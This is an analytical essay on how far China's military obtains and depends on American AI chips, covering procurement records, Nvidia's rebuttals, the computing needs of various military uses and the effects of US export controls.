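CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) analysed 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records, nearly all designed by four American companies (Nvidia, Intel, Xilinx and Microsemi). It found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon. The sample is tiny, but it is some evidence of what these buyers preferred, because in 2020 the United States did not yet restrict exports of AI chips as a class to China. CSET concluded that bans on named military buyers would probably fail and suggested controls based on a chip's technical features, which BIS introduced in October 2022.

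CSET's later work covers far more documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on this work and on newer documents. It reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, for both restricted and unrestricted chips. Units that wanted American compute most often asked to buy the chips outright.

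The most detailed count is in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), published by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It summarises WireScreen's analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 records list a particular accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer among the service branches.

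Not all of the 540 records are attempts to get round American law. The A100 came under control only in autumn 2022, about halfway through the period. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 limits, and WireScreen's 70 records for it fall in the year or so when it was legal to sell, though sellers needed a licence throughout the period to supply buyers on the Entity List. The more telling finding is that requests for the H100 and H800 continued after the October 2023 rule.

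The finding from a congressional commission sounds the most official but adds the least new evidence. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security risks of trade with China, and the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that China was trying to evade the controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for putting AI into weapons, command and logistics. But SANA's *The Chinese Army and American Nvidia Chips* (2026), an Arabic-language article from Syria's state news agency, says that the commission cited CSET's April review for its finding on Nvidia, so the finding and the review should count as one piece of evidence.

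### What the units asked for

McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. These characteristics determine how an object shows up on radar and to heat sensors, so the work could plausibly support stealth or target recognition. Sixteen chips usually fill two servers, which is plenty to run models of that size.

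Two months later, another request was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could help model weapons, among many other tasks. By then the H20 too needed a licence.

Some of the clearest military uses have little to do with AI. In January 2024, a Beijing division of the Cyberspace Force sought four servers with A100s and specified that they must support hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Hashcat works by trying enormous numbers of guesses, and a GPU can test many at once. Another cyber unit procured A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen says these purchases are consistent with a test range for practising attacks on networks.

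Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes a request for one of Nvidia's Jetson modules to go into a 33-pound robotic dog. The buyer later withdrew the request. The National University of Defense Technology, which kept getting banned Xeons after 2015, awarded a much larger contract to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. That contract was worth 396 million yuan, about $55 million, and was for a computing cluster of 474 nodes.

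The PLA also rents computing time. In a July 2024 request, it sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, about what 1,140 processor cores deliver in a year, and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s as well. WireScreen found a 20-million-yuan agreement under which the Joint Logistics Support Force buys GPU time by the hour from Paratera, a listed Chinese company. The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China, so there is no shipment to the army to block, although someone must first have brought them into the country.

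Purchases by universities are harder to interpret. According to Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, bought two H200s in October 2026. The university is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", civilian universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. In 2019, between 13 and 26 per cent of the employed graduates of six of them worked for Chinese defence contractors (there is no figure for the seventh). In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, a graduate of Beihang, another of the seven, said that military contracts were a small part of the university's work and compared it to American universities with Pentagon funding. Tyler Jost of Brown University replied, in effect, that the Communist Party's control over universities has no American equivalent.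 Both can be right, and a purchase by one of these universities is evidence that chips reach institutions that work for the military, but weaker evidence that the military uses them.

### Chinese models trained on American chips

The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any. A Chinese company buys or rents Nvidia chips, trains a model on them and releases it. A military unit then asks a contractor to build a system around the model, which can run on Huawei's chips or anyone else's. By 2022, CSET had noticed an earlier form of this, in which the PLA often bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, and those suppliers bought American-designed chips themselves.

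DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the newer requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range (a practice network for training) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025, a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, or for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

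DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, and such reliance on Western hardware is typical of Chinese developers. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites Epoch AI's finding that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's AI companies will also slow the PLA's adoption of advanced AI. This is the national-base version of the argument, and the DeepSeek requests are its best documentary support. They show that the armed forces have at least requested civilian technology.

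That alone does not support the conclusion, though. Chip controls can affect only models that companies have yet to train, because the PLA can keep using those it has already downloaded. The controls also matter only if the PLA needs the newest models, and models from 2025 could already translate and draft documents easily.

Many of the best open models are also available to everyone, including armies. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request was probably a version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its own model. If so, the laboratory wanted to run a modified American model, and the PLA could have obtained Llama even if DeepSeek had been denied chips.

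The link to American hardware may weaken as well. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, acknowledges that the Chinese company Zhipu has released a model trained on domestic chips. He also notes that many of the PLA's AI requests involve fairly small sums and short deadlines, which he takes as a sign that the PLA is trying out many applications cheaply to find the ones that work. It is too early to call these systems a military capability.

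### From a request to a chip in use

After winning a tender, a supplier still has to find the chips, usually on a grey market, and deliver them to the unit, which then has to install and use them. The procurement studies cover requests and awards well but barely cover these later steps.

John Costello, a former White House cyber official who wrote WireScreen's report, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. "Irrefutably" is too strong, because his records include suppliers' agreements to deliver on the military's terms but do not document final delivery. The Wire China also says the records do not indicate whether restricted items reached the military.

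A military buyer's contract with a known Nvidia dealer does not prove that the buyer got Nvidia chips. The Wire China found that since 2022 at least 23 of the 120 or more Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids from buyers on the Entity List or with military ties. Only some of those tenders listed Nvidia chips or matching specifications. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that its deals with military buyers had included no Nvidia products.

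Even so, it seems very likely that some of the chips arrived. Buyers kept specifying them for years, which would be odd if suppliers never delivered any. In 2022, a unit of the Cyberspace Force in Guangdong chose Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, to supply accelerators. It is unclear from the records whether it did so, but in 2024 the Commerce Department put sanctions on the company for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation. Gregory Allen, who now runs the firm Decision Tree Research, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China, some of them going to military AI research organisations. Allen knows the subject well, but he has also long argued for the controls.

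The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, had trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 rules. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to repost them in another form. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new kinds of suppliers, including shell companies. Reposted tenders may inflate the counts, since one unmet need can produce two or three records.

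Public tenders are only a sample of military purchasing, and nobody knows how representative they are. The most secret programmes presumably do not publish tenders. They might use more American chips than the units that do, or fewer, because they have the most to fear from tampered hardware. The studies also cannot show what share of the PLA's computing is American. WireScreen's 540 records are about 14 per cent of the 3,800 it examined. In the other 86 per cent, the buyer named no particular accelerator, so those records are not necessarily purchases of Chinese chips.

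Many of the tenders in CSET's collection require domestic technology, which is evidence against heavy reliance on Nvidia. But a buyer can formally meet that requirement and still get American chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) found that American accelerators were frequently hidden in records as parts of "domestic" servers. A unit would order a server from an approved Chinese brand, such as Sugon or Inspur, with Nvidia chips inside.

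McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not let them assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. They are right, because the records are consistent with deliveries of a few hundred chips or many thousands.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China can build up its armed forces without Nvidia's chips or any other American technology. After WireScreen's report, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said it "makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology", and compared this to the American military using Chinese technology.

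Chinese policy gives Huang's claim some support. Regulators in Beijing have raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips, customs officers have had orders to intercept some of them, and PLA rules encourage domestic purchases. But the tenders show that many units still asked for Nvidia chips by name as late as 2025. The New York Times raises the possibility that some buyers meant to take the chips apart to look for weaknesses or copy the design. That would not explain why one unit needed to run hashcat or why another wanted 10 million core hours. The records contradict Huang if he meant that the PLA would avoid American chips, but not necessarily if he meant that it would not depend on them, since an army can use a product for years without depending on it.

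Nvidia also says the quantities are trivial. Rizzo said advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than any of the tenders sought. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "as silly as it is untrue" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The numbers are small compared with a leading AI company's stock of chips. If each of WireScreen's 540 records was for sixteen chips and suppliers filled every order, the PLA would have received about 8,600 chips in seven years. Sixteen is only a guess at a typical order. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimates that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024 alone.

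"A few dozen" is hard to defend, however. The sixteen H100s and the four hashcat servers, at the usual eight chips per server, already come to 48, and those are two requests out of hundreds. If the 474-node cluster had even one accelerator in each node, it would hold about ten times as many. "Second-hand" is also a poor fit, since some PLA buyers insisted on H100s in their original packaging. The comparison with a network of 100,000 chips is little help in judging whether the chips were useful to the PLA, because a company needs that many to train a frontier model, while the units mostly asked for enough to run a finished model or a simulation. Smugglers can also meet that smaller need more easily.

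Nvidia's best reply is that China's own chips cover everything its armed forces could want, with "millions to spare". The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. Bresnick cites a much lower figure, 750,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips, which he says amounts to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Even the lower figure is many times the number sought in the tenders. The military has also awarded contracts to companies that advertised their use of Huawei's AI chips, according to an analysis of procurement records by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. If Beijing gave the PLA priority over other buyers, domestic production could probably cover the needs visible in the tenders.

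The claim is weaker for earlier years, when CSET could find no PLA orders for high-end Chinese chips, and it doesn't account for chip quality. NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns* reports a Reuters review of more than 150 documents from November 2026, which found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The projects are mostly civilian, some may never be finished, and the sum includes buildings and power systems. Still, they suggest that many Chinese buyers continue to consider domestic chips a poor substitute, or can't get enough of them. Military engineers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips have the same reasons to prefer Nvidia.

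The evidence supports Nvidia more strongly on its own conduct. WireScreen does not claim that the company knew of the military purchases, and Bresnick sees no indication that American companies supply the PLA, which he thinks probably buys from third-party distributors. Nvidia said, when asked about its Chinese partners, that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products from Nvidia. How carefully a supplier must check such partners depends partly on the law.

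Huang told members of Congress under oath on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia complies with American export law. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang also acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say he believed Nvidia's chips were among them.

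## Which military uses need the most advanced chips?

The quantities of chips in the PLA's tenders are hard to interpret without knowing how much computing the work takes. Sixteen H100s are a trivial purchase for a company that trains frontier models, but they would be plenty for a laboratory that wants to find ships in satellite photographs. The table ranks the main military uses roughly from least to most computing required. The ages are rough estimates, counted back from 2026.

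| Military use | Chips that are enough | How old they may be |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on board a missile or drone | Microcontrollers and signal-processing chips | Decades |
| Recognising targets on board | One small module, such as Nvidia's Jetson | Five years or more |
| Analysing images and signals | One to a few dozen GPUs | Eight or nine years |
| Simulating weapons | Anything from one GPU to tens of thousands, with good 64-bit arithmetic | Ten years or more for much design work, less for the largest simulations |
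| Language models for planning and intelligence | Two to sixteen data-centre GPUs for one unit | About six years |
| Cyber operations with a frontier model | A few servers for one operation, thousands of GPUs for very many | About six years, if somebody else has trained the model |
| Training a frontier model | 100,000 or more, with fast links | Three or four years |

How quickly a chip becomes too old depends on the job. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured the company's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most used in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the speed at which they read memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, a five-year-old chip is about eleven times slower than a new one at training, but only about three times slower at writing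 text, where memory is usually the bottleneck. An army that only runs models can therefore keep using old chips for much longer than a company that trains models.

### Chips in Russian weapons

The best evidence about the electronics in weapons comes from Ukraine, where investigators have been taking apart Russian missiles and drones since 2022. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, had identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers by September 2022, according to its report *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). All the cruise missiles the group examined used the same foreign parts for satellite navigation. Even a Kh-101 missile and a Ka-52 helicopter had identical parts in their on-board computers.

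A month earlier, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues had examined 27 of Russia's most modern systems for *Silicon Lifeline*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. They found at least 450 different foreign components, 317 of them apparently from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Many of the parts are also used in household goods such as microwaves and were not subject to export controls, as RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes.

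By August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. On 13 November, the agency's online database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 components in 214 weapons. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, drew on work by a group of journalists to report a much higher figure from Ukraine's prosecutors, over 16,000. The two offices evidently count different things. Neither total is a count of AI chips, or even of chips, since the database includes manufacturers of truck transmissions and model aircraft motors.

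Much of the electronics in Russian weapons is old. The War Zone's *Captured Russian Weapons Are Packed With U.S. Microchips* relays a claim by the Ukrainian military that the Kh-101's guidance electronics date from the 1960s and 1970s. Newly made parts are often simple too. The Insider reports that investigators found a microcontroller, a cheap chip that reads sensors and switches things on and off, in a Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv in August 2026. The chip, made by the Swiss company STMicroelectronics, was dated February 2026, so it reached the battlefield in about six months despite the sanctions.

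Some Russian weapons do without most imported chips. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, found that the remains of Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that Russia first fired at Ukraine in November 2024, contained many low- and medium-complexity chips from Russian and Belarusian factories. But by NAKO's analysis, 78 per cent of the navigation microelectronics in the Iskander missile are of American origin, and the dependence is greatest in precise signal processing. A targeted embargo might therefore still hurt Russia, but it would have to cover signal-processing chips, which the 2022 rule on AI accelerators doesn't.

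Recovered debris consistently shows that a missile can fly hundreds of kilometres and hit a building without any AI chip on board. Investigators can learn from debris which chips a missile carried, but not which ones engineers used to design it or train its software.

### Small Nvidia modules in drones

Recognising a target by its appearance takes more computing than following a route. For this, Russia has repeatedly used Nvidia's Jetson, a computer on a card sold for robots and machine vision. The Lancet-3 attack drone uses one to seek and track objects, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the newer Jetson Orin in the V2U, a drone that Russia was flying near Sumy (DroneXL, 2025). The agency also found an Orin in an upgraded Shahed, according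 to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136*.

On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported a Jetson module in the S-71 Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, and a Jetson can also serve as a general-purpose computer.

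The evidence from the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, is much firmer. On 6 July 2026, one killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation. Operators launched the drone towards the station, and software on board chose the final aim point. The Nvidia modules had no encryption, so Ukrainian examiners could read the stored terrain images and the list of objects the software looked for, including propane tanks. In earlier Russian drones, a pilot generally confirmed the target, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*.

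The drone missed the target it had selected because it failed to clear an apartment building. It struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The attack is good evidence that a small chip can select a target, but not that the system works well. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If that works, Russia's engineers will probably need better training images more than a faster chip.

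The module in the S-71 looks like an Orin NX, which has been on sale since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. Nvidia rates the Orin NX at up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Without skipping any, it performs about 78 trillion. The first American limit on AI chip exports, set in October 2022, was 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which corresponds to 600 trillion at 8 bits. The module that guides the weapon therefore runs at about an eighth of that limit.

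Washington could lower the limit to cover Jetsons, but the cheapest versions cost $249, and factories use them for jobs like checking gearboxes for defects. The United States already restricts exports to Russia for military use, and Nvidia says it doesn't sell Jetsons there. They still reach Russia, perhaps through the second-hand market, which Nvidia says it cannot track. Training the recognition software doesn't need restricted hardware either. The Ukrainian models that Gupta and Reddie describe have only millions of parameters, and a gaming card can train a network of that size in days. So for onboard guidance and recognition, the direct-use version of the argument fails as a case for controlling data-centre chips.

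### Analysing images, and simulating weapons

Computers on the ground can be larger, but image analysis takes fairly little computing power. Suppose a navy wants to look for ships across the whole South China Sea, about 3.5 million square kilometres. Satellite pictures with one pixel per square metre would contain 3.5 trillion pixels. A common type of detection network performs roughly 400,000 operations per pixel, so the search takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, could sustain perhaps 5 × 10¹³ operations a second on this work and would finish in about eight hours.

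A navy that wanted the answer every ten minutes would need about fifty V100s, and processing continuous video from hundreds of drones would take more. But satellites and labelled pictures of the right ships are much harder to get than the chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA is experimenting with AI to improve its awareness of activity at sea and in space, and warn that this could erode American advantages there. They may well be right, but a ban on the newest accelerators would do little to prevent it, because old ones are good enough.

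Weapons simulation is a harder case because there is no natural point at which an engineer has enough computing. Simulating a warhead or the air around a hypersonic missile means dividing space into small cells and calculating how each affects its neighbours at each time step. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many. The time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the calculation takes about sixteen times the work.

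But countries have designed very good weapons with very little computing. The warheads in the American arsenal derive from designs tested before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, performed under 3 billion 64-bit operations per second, and one H100 performs roughly 10,000 times as many.

The designers of those warheads could also check their calculations with a test explosion. China stopped testing in 1996, and a country that cannot test has to rely much more on simulation. The United States built El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 AMD accelerators, largely to maintain warheads it no longer tests. Nuclear simulation is the best argument for treating advanced chips as weapons equipment in the direct-use sense. It was also the original argument, since BIS's listings from 2015 onwards mostly concerned supercomputers.

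But the newest AI chips are not always the best ones for physical simulation, which usually needs 64-bit numbers, while AI works well with shorter, less precise ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic had become a lower priority for Nvidia, with its speed doubling every 2 to 3.8 years. The B300, a leading AI chip of 2025, is far slower at it than the H100 from 2022. A weapons laboratory might prefer the older chip, or a large number of ordinary processors. Controls based on AI performance could therefore become less and less suited to restricting this use, though they can still make the largest simulations slower and more expensive.

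### What sixteen H100s can do

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s. This is a small purchase, but sixteen H100s can hold eight copies of a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s.

At the H100's memory speed, a pair of chips needs about 21 milliseconds per token. Eight copies of the model, each serving one user, would together generate up to 380 tokens a second, or about 25 million words a day. That is a lot for translating intercepted messages or drafting staff papers, and the laboratory could get far more by processing several requests together.

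Older or cheaper chips would also work. Two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s, from 2020, can hold the same model and generate text at about 60 per cent of the speed. Engineers can also store each parameter in four bits, though this somewhat reduces the quality of the model's output. The model then takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

The laboratory could even adapt the model to its own work by training it further on military documents. Training on a billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of thumb for training compute. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40 per cent of that, so sixteen of them would finish in about 18 hours.

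Making a frontier model is on a completely different scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same sixteen chips this would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,500 years. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need around 160,000 H100s.

A small purchase of chips is thus enough to run a strong model, but far too few to train one. But a model with 70 billion parameters is no longer large. DeepSeek's full-sized models of early 2025 had about 670 billion, so sixteen H100s could hold only one copy at one byte per parameter. If the best open models keep growing, an army will need more chips to run them, though still a tiny fraction of what developers need to train them.

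For planning and intelligence work, the national-base version of the argument holds only if a staff officer with next year's model plans noticeably better than one with last year's, and nobody has tested this in public.

### Cyber operations

The claim that weapons rarely need advanced chips is largely right for missiles and drones but much weaker for cyber operations. Some cyber work has never needed such chips, and the password cracking for which one PLA unit wanted A100s also runs on gaming cards. But in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, found that these models can carry out long cyber operations. In such an intrusion the attacker has to find a weakness, get in, steal passwords and move on to the next machine, and a small recognition model of the sort that steers a drone cannot do any of these tasks.

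The skill comes from large training runs, so an armed force that wants it has to train a frontier model, steal one, or wait until a company releases an open model that is good enough. The PLA has shown interest in the last option with its request for a practice network that works with DeepSeek. Running the model also takes compute. If one attempt at a break-in uses 10 million tokens, sixteen H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could make about three attempts a day at the pace worked out above. That is useful against one chosen target, but a campaign against thousands of networks would need thousands of chips.

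Delay also matters more for cyberattacks than for drones. A tank looks much the same from year to year, so software that recognises it stays useful, but software companies repair the flaws they find. If defenders have better models than the attacker, they can find and fix many of the flaws that the attacker's model would have exploited, so a lag of a year or two could put the attacker at a disadvantage for as long as it lasts. However, many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for years, and an old model would be enough to attack them.

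These tests fall far short of showing a military advantage. A test network has no alert defender fighting back, and cyberattacks have so far had little effect on the outcome of wars. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used, but Ukraine kept fighting. Frontier models might make such attacks far more frequent, or they might help defenders at least as much as attackers.

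Still, this is the best current example of a military use that depends on frontier training, and it counts against Gupta and Reddie's view that compute is a poor guide to danger. They include cyber operations among the tasks that specialised systems can do on less restricted hardware, and they are probably right about a single tool that looks for one kind of flaw. But the 2026 results concern general models that carry out operations with many steps, and those models have come from the largest developers.

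### Training a frontier model

The newest hardware makes an overwhelming difference only in training frontier models, and even that can be done with old chips at greater expense. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a developer with four-year-old chips would need about seven times as many as one with new chips, plus the electricity and links to run them. They also calculate that the recent loosening of the American rules could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. A buyer can make up for a 3.54-fold gap by buying more chips, but at 23.6-fold a project that needed 160,000 controlled chips would need nearly 4 million uncontrolled ones.

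The decisive-AI version of the argument depends on this use, but apart from cyber operations, most of the military benefits are still forecasts, such as OpenAI's scenario in which submarines can no longer hide. The controls can do very little about the kind of AI used in the attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and they can do the most about a kind whose military value is still largely unproven.

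## Have the restrictions held back China's AI?

Chinese companies have released much better AI models since October 2022, but this progress is little evidence of whether the controls have held them back. Export controls can only slow a rival down, so the right comparison is with the models these companies would have built if they could have kept buying chips freely. The gap between China and the United States is also a poor measure of the controls' effect, because China was already behind in 2022 and American companies spend far more on AI.

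The controls might also slow China's AI in general without slowing its military AI. A year's delay to DeepSeek's next model, for example, would not affect a drone that runs a small recognition program on a Jetson module. There is a fair amount of evidence about the controls' effect on China's AI in general, but very little about their effect on its military AI.

### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. It compared each chip with an H100 by total processing performance, the measure in American rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic. By this measure, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the processing performance, so its total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's,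 or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

Other forecasts are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates about 4 per cent, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips. Feith cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, based on comparing Huawei with all American production. The Council's paper and Feith both favour the controls, but their figures would have to be off by a factor of several to change the overall conclusion.

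DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025, with Huawei far ahead of Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu. It puts their share of the world market at about 13 per cent. This is much higher than Epoch's figure, probably because a count of chips doesn't reflect how weak each one is.

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But it reads its memory slightly faster, which matters more for inference. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. A Chinese company that only wants to run models has therefore lost much less than one that wants to train them, provided it can get the chips.

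Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, while another 750,000 use slower memory and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile held more than 10 million stacks before the American restriction of December 2024, but Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

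The other limit is lithography. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch expects this ratio to persist until 2030. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China three to five years behind TSMC in making processors and three to four years behind the leaders in memory.

These shortages are the best evidence that the controls work, since they appear exactly where the bans apply. China's memory makers and chip factories were already behind before 2022, but a Chinese company could still buy foreign parts or finished Nvidia chips, so the manufacturing lag did not have to leave it short of compute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also found in November 2026 that the gap in computing power remains significant, primarily because of American export restrictions, according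 to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

### What gets past the controls

Huawei's chips provide only part of China's compute. For the first year, the biggest hole in the restrictions was that Nvidia could legally sell China its A800 and H800 chips. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration had realised by December 2022 that these chips defeated the purpose of the rule, but it took until October 2023 to block them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though some of this was for chips that few people use for AI. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, so its success is better evidence that the first rule was badly written than that chips don't matter.

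Smuggling grew once the legal substitutes were gone. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) cites reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The Financial Times found that sellers in China sold at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. If the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is right and each was about as good as an H100, the chips smuggled that year had about a sixth of the total computing power of those Huawei will make in 2026, and well under 1 per cent of that of Nvidia's output.

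The Reuters review covers Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion, but it is weaker evidence of leakage than that total suggests. Mint lists five of the projects, in Fujian, Shaanxi, Jilin, Inner Mongolia and Gansu, which make up about 14 billion yuan of the 23 billion yuan total. The largest, in Fujian, was still looking for commercial partners. In Gansu, a builder won a contract for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia processors, but the documents do not show that any arrived. A cluster in Wuxi is running, but its H800s may have been bought in the year when they were legal, and since January 2026 buyers have also been able to get H200s under licence.

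Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* relays an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. DePue made the claim in a post on X, and it needs stronger evidence. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access will test the larger estimate, because providers can cut off access to rented chips but not to smuggled ones.

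This helps explain why Nvidia says it has no share of China's market for data-centre chips, while the research firm IDC, cited by NDTV, put Nvidia at 34 per cent of Chinese AI accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. Nvidia is describing its own ability to compete and sell in China, while IDC is describing what reached buyers.

### How far behind the models are

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises an Institute for Progress analysis that estimates a 16-fold US advantage in training compute. The institute calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, but puts the actual lead at around 6.5. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

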